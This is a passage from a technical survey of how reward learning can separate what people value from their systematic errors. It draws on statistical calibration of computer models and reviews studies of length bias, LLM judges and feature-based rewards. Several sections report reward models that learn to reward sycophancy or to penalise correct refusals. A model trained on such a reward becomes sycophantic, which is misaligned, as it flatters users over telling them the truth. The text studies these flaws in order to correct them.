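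This result covers a constant bias. Confirmation bias changes with a person's beliefs, because people discount failures more the surer they already are. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can detect a strong form of it by making an option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user gives up on the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect it without causing failures.

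### Simplicity does not fix the division

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a more general preference for simple explanations could not succeed where a kernel fails. They call the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner, which contains all of the person's reasoning, including the mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data could add nothing.

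Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour. This holds because, for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs that behaviour. Without some assumption about the planner, a system also has no safe policy, because whatever it does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann then measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They construct three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

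- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

A short program can convert any explanation into the behaviour it predicts, and another can convert that behaviour into each of the absurd explanations. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. A similar step reverses the signs of the true reward and the planner. For example, Alice, who finished her paper on the last day, might value finishing but procrastinate, or she might hate finishing and be bad at avoiding it in a way that produces the same behaviour. The second explanation is only a few symbols longer than the first.

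Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is open to doubt, because a detailed explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where a law that lists every event would fit all the observations, yet physicists use simplicity with great success.

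These objections do not rule out the reversed reward, because its simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. Someone who only wants to predict what Alice does can use either explanation, but a system that acts for her would do opposite things depending on which one it used.

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions beyond simplicity, combined with enough data, would be sufficient for the task. They call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Bradley-Terry already includes one, that people are more likely to choose the response with the higher reward. This rules out the reversed reward, but an unrestricted δ makes it possible again.

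### Good predictions with a useless reward

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument without the formal theory. He assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to extract what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only allow a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

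Machine learning normally selects models by how well they predict, and Christiano points out that this standard does not help separate good decisions from bad ones. A Kennedy-O'Hagan fit has the same limitation, since the likelihood depends only on the sum of the reward and δ. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that the approach extends to designing a city or running a company.

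Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the error model from data. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Some planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, discounted the future hyperbolically, or misjudged how often their moves would go astray. Each type also had a version that chose with Boltzmann noise, making twelve types in all. The learning system received 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network as the planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way on every grid.

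In one version, the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. It learned the planner from those, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. A second version was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. A third version, also without rewards, adjusted both together without the initial training.

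The table also includes networks that imitated a fixed model of the person, and an exact planning algorithm. The first two columns of results are for the optimal demonstrator. "Reward earned" is the percentage of the maximum reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward.

| Planner | Actions predicted on new grids | Reward earned | Reward earned, average of all 12 types |
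|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 61.3% | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 59.8% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned jointly from an optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| Network, learned jointly with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact algorithm | 25.7% | 98.1% | 71.9% |

The joint fit with no special start predicted actions best but inferred an almost worthless reward. The exact algorithm predicted actions worst, partly because several moves are often equally good, but inferred the best reward for the optimal demonstrator. An analyst who chose between these methods by how well they predicted actions would have chosen the one that inferred the worse reward.

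On average, both of the successful learned planners did better than either fixed assumption, so learning people's biases can help. But neither planner learned from the unexplained behaviour alone. One also had a set of known rewards, and the other relied on the assumption that people are nearly optimal.

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to the network, which only approximates planning, and expect better networks to reduce it. That explanation seems right for the gap between 87 and 98 per cent, but less plausible for the joint fit's 2.6 per cent, because that network already predicted well. All the people were simulated and the tasks were small, so the percentages may not carry over to real behaviour.

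### Rigid simulators and flexible reward models

A physical simulator is usually much less flexible than a reward model. The plume formula for Tomsk-7 had two unknown inputs and 695 measurements to match, so most possible errors would leave a visible misfit. But even an inflexible model can hide much of its error by changing its parameters. In the simple machine, with dense observations between 0.1 and 4, lowering the efficiency from 0.65 to 0.565 accounts for 95 per cent of the squared size of the losses. The other 5 per cent is enough to show that the model is wrong, but not to identify the true efficiency.

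A neural reward model may leave nothing for the discrepancy to explain. If each request has only two responses, a large enough network can match the log-odds of every pair. In the Gaussian process calculation, this corresponds to a reward with a very large prior variance. If that variance is 100 and the variance of the bias is 1, the calculation attributes 99 per cent of every difference to the reward.

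Ordinary training has no explicit prior, but it still divides each score between reward and bias. Suppose the reward r and the bias d are tables of scores that start at zero and carry no penalty. The likelihood depends on r(A) + d(A), so its slope is the same with respect to both. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves the two scores in proportion to their learning rates. If the reward's rate is four times the bias's, the reward ends up with 80 per cent of the total, this time because of the learning rates, which engineers usually choose for speed and stability.

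Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar effect. They wrote annotator biases either as one free number per annotator or as a shared average plus individual deviations. Both versions can express the same biases, but under gradient descent the average moves more slowly in the version with one number per annotator, by a factor equal to the number of annotators. This difference in speed affected how much of the bias their method removed.

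Additional flexibility can also create ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that gives each response a standard deviation as well as an average reward. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same number changes no predicted preference, so the choices cannot determine the scale of the rewards, as they would with the usual fixed noise.

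Real networks do not fit the labels perfectly, because they share parameters across requests and training often stops before they have memorised every label. This leaves some misfit for δ to explain, but it consists of whatever is hard for the network to learn, which need not be human error. A liking for long or agreeable answers is a simple pattern that recurs across thousands of requests, so a network can probably learn it early. A justified preference that matters only in a few unusual medical questions is harder to learn and more likely to end up in δ.

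A designer could make the reward more like a physical simulator by restricting it to a few features. The discrepancy would then have to account for more of people's behaviour, including some that reflects what they value. If a cyclist's reward includes only minutes of travel and metres of climb, and the cyclist takes a longer route along the river for the view, δ will include the love of scenery as if it were a mistake.

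## Assumptions that could separate reward from discrepancy

People's choices do not determine how a score divides between reward and discrepancy, so an analyst has to add an assumption to separate them. In calibration, some statisticians redefine the parameter so that the measurements determine it. Others add knowledge about the error, such as where it is zero or which direction it takes.

### Defining the parameter as the best fit

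Tuo and Wu defined the right θ as the value with the smallest L2 error. L2 calibration estimates this value in two steps, which *Sobolev Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes and generalises. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to the noisy measurements without using the computer model, then chooses the θ whose output has the smallest integrated squared distance from that curve. Under suitable conditions, the error in the estimated θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of measurements, so four times as many measurements halve the error.

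The result depends on how the analyst defines distance. Between 0 and 1, the errors sin 2πx and sin 10πx have the same L2 size, but the second oscillates five times as fast. Someone simulating a self-driving car may need the right speed and acceleration as well as the right position, and would then prefer the error that oscillates more slowly. Zhang and Wang let the analyst penalise errors in slope too, and acknowledge that the parameter's definition depends on the user's criteria.

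*Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives an example of how much the choice matters. The real curve is 4x + x sin 5x for x between 0 and 1, and the model is the straight line θx. The best θ is about 3.6 under the L2 distance, about 3.2 if errors in slope also count, and about 3.1 under the norm of Plumlee's Kennedy-O'Hagan kernel. In the simple machine, the efficiency was the slope of the real curve at zero, which is 4 in this example. None of the three definitions gives that value, however many measurements there are.

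### The orthogonal Gaussian process

Plumlee built the best-fit definition into the Bayesian method. Let y(x) be the real response. If θ minimises the integral of (y(x) − η(x, θ))² and is not at the edge of its permitted range, the derivative of that integral with respect to θ is zero. Since y(x) − η(x, θ) is the discrepancy δ(x), this means that

∫ g(x) δ(x) dx = 0, where g(x) = ∂η(x, θ)/∂θ

The gradient g(x) is the change in the model's output when θ increases slightly. The constraint rules out any discrepancy that a small change in θ could partly reproduce. If the model has several parameters, each has its own constraint.

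A plain Gaussian process prior gives most of its probability to functions that violate the constraint. Plumlee replaces its kernel k with

k_θ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x′)

where h(x) = ∫ g(u) k(x, u) du and H = ∬ g(u) g(u′)ᵀ k(u, u′) du du′. As Chakraborty, Walsh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Orthogonal calibration via posterior projections with applications to the Schwarzschild model*, this is the covariance that remains after conditioning the original process on zero overlap with the gradient. The calculation is the same as conditioning a temperature curve on an exact reading at noon, except that the "reading" is an integral over the whole curve.

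Plumlee's main illustration is the falling ball, this time with both the initial speed and gravity unknown. With an initial speed of 1.5 metres per second and gravity of 6, instead of the true 1 and 10, the model follows the real path closely throughout the first second, ending at 3.50 metres when the ball's real height is 3.52. When gravity was the only free parameter, its best-fitting value was 7.41. Also freeing the initial speed improves the fit but moves gravity further from its true value.

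Plumlee fitted eight noisy observations of the ball. With a plain discrepancy term, the posterior still allowed widely different model curves even when the noise was small. With the orthogonal term, the spread narrowed until the curves were hard to distinguish from the real path. Plumlee counts this as an improvement, and it is one for somebody who wants the model to track the ball. But the posterior for gravity also concentrates near 6, which misleads somebody who wants to know gravity.

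### Why absorption remains

In the simple machine, the model is βx and its gradient with respect to β is x, so the constraint is ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0. At the true efficiency of 0.65, friction makes the discrepancy negative at every effort. The integral is therefore negative, and the orthogonal prior rules out the true efficiency. With observations spread evenly between 0.1 and 4, only the best-fitting efficiency, 0.565, satisfies the constraint.

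In the earlier calculation with observations at x = 2 and x = 4, if the constraint applies at those two points, it becomes 2δ(2) + 4δ(4) = 0. The least-squares estimate of β depends on the measurements only through 2z(2) + 4z(4), and an orthogonal δ adds nothing to that sum. The posterior for β therefore has a mean of 0.552 and a standard deviation of 0.022, the same as with no discrepancy term. The plain discrepancy term raised the standard deviation to 0.079, but with the orthogonal term the true value is again more than four standard deviations from the mean.

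The same holds for any model that is linear in its parameters, if the prior on them is flat and the constraint covers the observed inputs with equal weight. Orthogonality does make a difference when the observations cover only part of the region of interest. In Plumlee's example with the curve 4x + x sin 5x, the observations stopped at x = 0.8. The posterior without a discrepancy term was narrow and missed the best-fitting value for the whole region, while the posterior with the orthogonal term was wider and centred near that value.

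In reward learning, the effect of orthogonality depends on what the reward can represent. If every response has its own free score, the reward can produce any set of score differences, so an orthogonal δ contains only cycles, and all of a labeller's liking for agreement stays in the reward. If there are only two responses per request, no cycle is possible and δ is zero. Under the Gaussian process priors, the reward's share of each difference depended on the assumed variances and could be 80 per cent or 20 per cent. Orthogonality removes this dependence by assigning to the reward everything it can represent.

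Chakraborty and colleagues make the method easier to apply to inputs such as text, for which a good kernel is hard to find. They allow any flexible method for estimating δ, such as an ensemble of decision trees, and then subtract the estimate's overlap with the gradient. This allows more choices of δ without changing which reward the procedure converges to.

### The length of an answer

Labellers often prefer longer answers. Let q and l be the differences in quality and length between two responses, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. Suppose labellers choose with log-odds of

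1.0 · q + 0.5 · l

and that the 0.5 is entirely a mistake. If the model leaves out length, quality takes over part of its effect. A pair that differs by 1 in quality differs by 0.6 in length on average, so the estimated weight on quality is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. (This is the least-squares fit to the log-odds. Fitting individual win-loss labels by maximum likelihood gives about 1.26.)

An orthogonal discrepancy also gives a weight of 1.3 on quality, because it must be uncorrelated with q and so can contain only 0.5(l − 0.6q), the effect of length beyond what quality predicts. Estimating a free length term together with the weight on quality gives the correct weights, 1.0 on quality and 0.5 on length. The designer can then drop the length term.

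If the designer requires the final reward to be uncorrelated with length, the correction goes too far, because the fit subtracts everything that length predicts. The log-odds rise by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for each unit of length, so subtracting 1.1l leaves q − 0.6l.

| Treatment of length | Weight on quality in the final reward | Weight on length in the final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the model | 1.3 | 0 |
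| Orthogonal discrepancy, then dropped | 1.3 | 0 |
| Free length term, then dropped | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reward made uncorrelated with length | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The difference between 1.3 and 1.0 matters when the reward includes both quality and something unrelated to length. If politeness also has a true weight of 1.0, for example, a weight of 1.3 on quality means the trained system gives up too much politeness for quality. If the reward depended only on quality, the difference would be a harmless change of scale.

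The free length term works because the calculation treats quality as a measured quantity. An ordinary reward network takes the whole text as input and can infer its length, so it could put 1.0q + 0.5l into the reward and leave the length term at zero. The designer has to prevent this by restricting the reward to features that measure quality. If those features also increase with length, so that measured quality is q + 0.2l, the fitted length term is 0.3l and the other 0.2l stays in the reward.

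Another assumption in the example was that length has no value. Suppose instead that half of its effect is something people want, because longer answers tend to contain a needed explanation. The true reward is then 1.0q + 0.25l. Dropping the whole length term gives an error of -0.25l, and keeping it gives an error of +0.25l. The uncorrected reward of 1.3q also has a typical error of 0.25, so the correction does not reduce the typical error. The choices determine the coefficient of 0.5 on length, but not how much of it is a mistake.

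### Where people are reliable, and which way they err

Engineering knowledge about friction improved the estimate of efficiency by constraining the discrepancy to be zero at very low effort and negative at higher effort. Both kinds of assumption have counterparts in reward learning.

Labellers may judge well on questions whose answers they know. Suppose they prefer the correct answer to an agreeable false one with log-odds of 1 on these questions, but prefer the false one with log-odds of 0.5 on unfamiliar questions. If δ is zero on familiar questions and the true reward difference between the correct and false answers is the same on both kinds of question, that difference is 1, and the discrepancy on unfamiliar questions is 1.5 in favour of the false answer.

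The second condition held for the machine because its efficiency was the same at every effort, so low-effort observations were informative about high effort. It can fail for a neural reward model, which can weight correctness differently from one topic to the next. Labels on familiar questions then don't determine its scores on unfamiliar ones. The first condition also limits precision. If labellers have an unknown bias on familiar questions, with a prior standard deviation of 0.3, the reward difference stays uncertain by at least 0.3 no matter how many labels there are.

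Knowing only the sign of the bias gives a bound on the false answer's true lead, not an estimate. If labellers never penalise agreement, that lead is at most the observed 0.5 and could be negative. The analyst would have to know that the bias is larger than 0.5 to conclude that the correct answer deserves the higher reward.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) put sign constraints on the reward itself. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 behaviours and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each response on every behaviour and also ranked the responses, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the rankings. When Google's Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, sycophancy had a positive fitted weight, although the constitution discourages it.

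Because the weight had a name, Gaebler and colleagues could see the problem and replace the weight with a penalty. They then measured the gap between the trained models' ratings of the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. Larger penalties reduced this gap, even on a type of text excluded from training. They got similar results when they instead prohibited negative weights on desirable behaviours and positive weights on undesirable ones. This constraint prevents a reward for sycophancy but does not guarantee a penalty, because it allows a weight of zero.

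Their rubric also blocked a bias towards gender stereotypes, because one item records whether a response treats men and women differently but no item records which group benefits. The researchers altered preference labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as more labels were altered. With the rubric, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed. The separation works because, as with presentation order, the reward cannot represent the error. A rubric can also leave out things that people value, and the reward then won't reflect them.

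### Finding the features in the data

A designer can only name the features that come to mind. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract candidate features from the feedback data instead. They compute the difference between the embeddings of two responses and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few of 32 learned features. A language model then describes each feature. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that a response is preferred, controlling for the difference in word count so that the estimate doesn't include the effect of length.

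Across seven data sets, these features predicted preferences better than chance, with an average of 67 per cent of the improvement a neural reward model achieved. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25), with no loss in overall performance.

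We can't tell from a feature's effect alone whether that effect is an error. In the Community Alignment data set, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators were indifferent to the environment, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the users' requests. The annotators were right about those responses, but applying the same penalty to an answer about solar panels would be a mistake. A discrepancy term for sustainability would therefore need to depend on the request as well as the response.

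### Reweighting the training pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) correct a bias without naming it, using RM-Bench to specify the correction. RM-Bench presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the incorrect answer has the richer style. A reward model that relies on length and formatting does well on Easy comparisons and badly on Hard ones.

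Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions with a low loss on a training pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They used these correlations to calculate a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, aiming to make the model better on Hard comparisons and worse on Easy ones. They swapped the winner and loser in pairs with negative weights, then retrained the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sets of weights, one based on the overall results and the other on separate results for five subject areas.

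| Test | Original model | Overall target | Target by subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| Easy, requests the model should answer despite safety concerns | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |

The overall target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points with little loss on the separate benchmark RewardBench 2. But in the last row, where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, accuracy fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had swapped the labels of more than a quarter of these pairs and given them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting these pairs' weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points.

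This is a version of the length example in which the preference for length is partly justified, because a helpful answer is longer than a refusal. Correcting for length therefore also removed some of the preference for helping. The target by subject area avoided most of that damage, but it gained less on Hard comparisons and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The benchmark provides the outside assumption here, because its designers decided which answers are correct regardless of style. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it is not a fully independent test.

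### Subtracting a feature from the reward

A more common correction edits the reward and leaves the training data unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write its standard form as a regression. The designer approximates the learned reward by a weighted sum of named features, then subtracts the term for the unwanted one. In the length example, the designer subtracts 0.5l if the regression includes both quality and length, but 1.1l if it includes only length, which overcorrects the reward to q − 0.6l. Lamparth and colleagues stress that the subtraction removes an association rather than a cause, and that separating the wanted part of a feature from the unwanted part would require stronger assumptions, such as interventions or reference labels.

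When researchers removed a direction associated with agreement from the internal activations of five reward models, the results varied by model, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). The test measured how often a reward model that was otherwise right switched to a wrong answer the user had suggested. On one set of questions, this rate fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent for Skywork-Qwen-8B. On another, it rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

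Higher accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is also weak evidence that a correction has removed a bias. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction, one that shifts the problem to another feature, and one that lowers the true reward can all produce identical results on such a set. In their experiment, a length penalty made a language model's answers shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out such failures.

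### Cutting the feedback

In a full Bayesian analysis, every observation can change the estimate of every unknown. Modular or "cut" inference blocks some of these influences by estimating one part of the model from the data best suited to it, then using the result in the rest of the analysis without letting the remaining data revise it. Plumlee, citing Liu, Bayarri and Berger's *Modularization in Bayesian Analysis* (2009), does this when a computer model is too slow to run at every input needed. He fits a faster stand-in for the model to the computer runs alone, so that the physical measurements cannot distort it.

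Cutting the feedback between reward and discrepancy does not help separate them if both are fitted to the same comparisons. In the length example, fitting quality first gives it a weight of 1.3, and the length term is fitted to what remains. Fitting length first gives length a weight of 1.1, and the weight on quality is then only 0.64. The weight on quality therefore depends on which is fitted first, and neither order gives 1.0.

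A cut is more useful when one part of the model has its own data. A designer could ask labellers to compare answers with copies padded with empty sentences. If padding adds nothing of value, their preference for the padded copies measures only the mistaken part of the length effect. If that part is 0.25, the designer can fix it at that value and fit the rest of the reward to the ordinary comparisons, which leaves the correct 1.0q + 0.25l. Without the cut, a hundred thousand ordinary comparisons could outweigh a few hundred padded ones whenever some other part of the model is wrong. But with the cut, the ordinary comparisons can't correct any error in the 0.25. The estimate would be too low, for example, if labellers noticed the padding and disliked it.

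### Shrinking towards a best estimate

A shrinkage prior keeps an unknown near zero, or near some other default, unless the data strongly support moving it away. *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (Myhill, Martinez and Russcher, 2026) starts from an expert's best estimate of each parameter and adds a correction that may vary with the input. The prior pulls this correction towards zero. The model also includes an orthogonal discrepancy for the errors that no change of parameters can explain.

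The simple machine shows how a good prior estimate and a discrepancy term can complement each other. Suppose an engineer estimates the efficiency at 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Without a discrepancy term, combining this estimate with the two observations gives 0.606 with a standard deviation of 0.015, almost three standard deviations below the true value. With the plain discrepancy term, the result is 0.643 with a standard deviation of 0.019. The term gives the observations less weight, so the result stays close to the engineer's estimate. An orthogonal term would give 0.606 again.

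The same calculation would barely correct a bad estimate. If the engineer had said 0.75, the result with the plain discrepancy term would be 0.737. Myhill and colleagues concede that their method is still subject to the limits on what data can identify, and they recommend repeating the analysis with different priors to see which corrections come from the data.

A prior that shrinks only the discrepancy toward zero does little to separate it from a flexible reward. If the reward can fit every choice and has no penalty of its own, the solution with the lowest penalty sets the discrepancy to zero and attributes every choice to the reward. The prior therefore has to constrain the reward too, which requires someone to make a best estimate of what people value before looking at their choices.

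### Who knows how people err

An engineer can learn about friction from physics and from experiments on other machines. Some human errors can be studied in a similar way. For example, swapping the order of two answers reveals the effect of position, which is an error because an answer is no better for coming first. Experiments can also measure how strongly length, tone or agreement affects choices, but calling those effects errors requires a judgment about what people should want.

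Developers and benchmark designers currently make most of these judgments. Gaebler and colleagues leave it to model builders to decide which influences are unwanted, and they note that neither a constitution nor preference data settles whose values a model should reflect. An assumption that suits one group of labellers may also be wrong for another. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in the HH-RLHF data, so a fixed sign for humour would be wrong for at least one group. A safety benchmark supported the researchers' decision to reverse the votes against refusals on LMArena, but the users who cast those votes may not have considered them mistakes.

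## Estimating the discrepancy from more trusted judgments

A designer can learn what an error looks like from the data if some of the labels are free of it. The most common case is a proxy judge, which labels comparisons for a fraction of the cost of a person but differs systematically from people in its choices. The designer can usually afford human labels for some comparisons and treat those as the trusted labels. The discrepancy is then the difference between the judge's labels and the human ones.

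The judge's labels alone would not be enough to estimate the discrepancy. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 48 sets of AI judgments and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a term for the judge's preference for elaborate answers. The likelihood was the same however they divided the scores between quality and this preference, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The correction therefore depends on its prior, which assumes that quality and elaboration are uncorrelated. The correction helped on LLMBar, a benchmark with bad answers that look good, but made things worse on SummEval and Nectar, where answers with better reference labels also tend to be longer.

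### One reward and two kinds of labels

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, fit both kinds of labels together:

human log-odds = X · θ

judge log-odds = X · θ + W · a

X lists the differences between two responses in the features that the reward can use, and θ lists their weights. W lists the features of the comparison that affect the judge's error, with weights a. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

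W · a is a discrepancy term on the log-odds that uses a few features instead of the Gaussian process Kennedy and O'Hagan would have used. Unlike δ in the Kennedy-O'Hagan equation, which affects every measurement, this term affects only the judge's labels, so the human labels provide information only about θ.

Suppose that humans choose with log-odds of 1.0q + 0.2l, where q and l are the differences in quality and length, and that the judge chooses with log-odds of 1.0q + 0.7l. If W contains only length, the human labels determine the weights 1.0 and 0.2, the judge's labels determine 1.0 and 0.7, and a is the difference between the length weights, 0.5. Unlike the free length term, this approach doesn't require assuming that length is worthless, because the human labels determine how much it counts.

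Thousands of judge labels help estimate the weight on quality more precisely, but they barely help estimate the weight on length, because the labels depend on that weight only through its sum with a.

### Why a calibrated judge can still mislead

Calibrating the judge against human labels once and then treating its labels as human would be simpler, but the calibration can fail when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a judge gives the longer answer a 70 per cent chance of winning in every comparison, while people choose it 80 per cent of the time on technical questions and 60 per cent of the time on casual ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated, because people choose the longer answer in 70 per cent of all comparisons. If the designer then collects labels only for casual questions, the judge's figure is 10 points too high.

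Such changes are routine, because labelling budgets are limited and designers select the comparisons that seem most informative. Let δ now be the judge's error in probability, meaning its chance of choosing the first response minus the humans' chance. Du and colleagues show that these errors shift the fitted reward when the average of δ · X over the selected comparisons is not zero.

In their example, the humans are indifferent, so the true θ is zero, but the judge chooses the first response 60 per cent of the time. The reward has one feature, which differs by 3, 2 or −1 between the two responses. If these differences make up 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the data, the average of δ · X is 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.7) = 0, and fitting the judge's labels gives the correct θ. If the three differences are equally common, the same judge's errors no longer cancel, so the average is 0.13 and the fitted θ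 is about 0.115. A joint model with a constant in W would recover θ = 0 from either mix.

### What the extra term costs

Estimating a uses up some of the information in the judge's labels. Take θ and a to be single numbers. Near the best fit, the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic, so if θ is wrong by h and a is wrong by b, it falls by

½(Ah² + 2Chb + Db²)

Here A is the information about θ that the labels would provide if a were known, D is the information about a, and C measures how far changes in the two have the same effect on the labels. For any error h in θ, some error b in a compensates for it as well as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = −(C/D)h, and the fall in log-likelihood is then ½(A − C²/D)h². The information that remains about θ is therefore A − C²/D. With several parameters, A, C and D are matrices and the formula becomes

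I_eff = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

Suppose each judge label carries one unit of information about θ and one about a, with an overlap of 0.9. Suppose also that each human label carries one unit about θ, and that there is one human label for every ten judge labels. Per judge label, A is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and I_eff is 1.1 − 0.81 = 0.29. The table gives the results for other overlaps, with the standard error of θ for 1,000 judge labels and 100 human labels.

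| Overlap | Information about θ per judge label | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

When W contains the same features as X, the judge's labels identify only the sum θ + a, so only the human labels help estimate θ.

Leaving out the discrepancy term would be worse. At an overlap of 0.9, the analyst would report a standard error of 0.030, but the estimate of θ would be off by 82 per cent of a (0.9/1.1). If a is 0.5, the error is 0.41, more than thirteen times the reported standard error.

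A prior on *a* recovers some of the lost information, but only up to a limit. Suppose the overlap is complete and *a* has a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Unlimited judge labels would reveal θ + *a* exactly but leave θ with a standard deviation of 0.2, as 25 human labels would. The same limit applies to a Gaussian process discrepancy that can match any change in the reward. Judge labels can then narrow the estimate of the reward only to the extent that the prior keeps the discrepancy small.

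Du and colleagues measured the benefit and the drawback in a simulation with 3,840 judge labels and 3,840 human labels. The judge chose the first response 60 per cent of the time when the humans were evenly split. The measure was regret, the value that a system loses by training on the estimated reward instead of the true one. Value includes a penalty for moving away from the system's starting behaviour. The table gives the average regret multiplied by 3,840.

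| Discrepancy term | Regret × 3,840 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.56 |
| One constant, which is correct | 0.70 |
| The constant and one unnecessary feature | 0.76 |
| A separate value for each of the six kinds of comparison | 4.02 |

The correct term cut the regret by a factor of almost 40, and adding one unnecessary feature did little harm. The most flexible term removed all the information in the judge's labels, so its result is the same as using the human labels alone. The model without a discrepancy term was also the most overconfident. Its own formula predicted 0.39, the lowest figure of the four.

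### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Du and colleagues also used their formula to choose which comparisons the judge should label. Their method selects a set of comparisons that makes I_eff large, giving more weight to the errors in θ that would most change the trained system's behaviour. A matched design is the same except that it uses A instead of I_eff, so it ignores the overlap when selecting comparisons. Both designs then fit the same joint model to the labels.

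They tested the methods on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), with labels from 17 AI judges. The 15 budgets combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and they ran each budget on 15 random splits of the data. The reward had two features computed from embeddings of the responses. W had a constant and one learned feature that predicted where the judge would differ from the humans. The table gives averages over all judges, budgets and splits.

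| Labels used | Regret (×10⁻³) | Accuracy on new human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human, and judge on random comparisons | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human, and judge on comparisons from the matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human, and judge on comparisons from their method | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Their method had 29 per cent less regret than the matched design and did better in 14 of the 15 splits. The gain tended to be larger for judges with more overlap between reward and discrepancy, as the formula predicts, and it shrank as the number of judge labels grew. D-optimal design, a standard method that maximizes information about the reward overall, had a regret of 2.45 and roughly matched their method at the largest budgets.

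The gain in accuracy over the matched design was only 0.06 percentage points. Accuracy changes only when the predicted winner changes, so it can miss improvements in the estimated strength of a preference. Still, a designer who only wants to predict votes would have done about as well by selecting comparisons at random.

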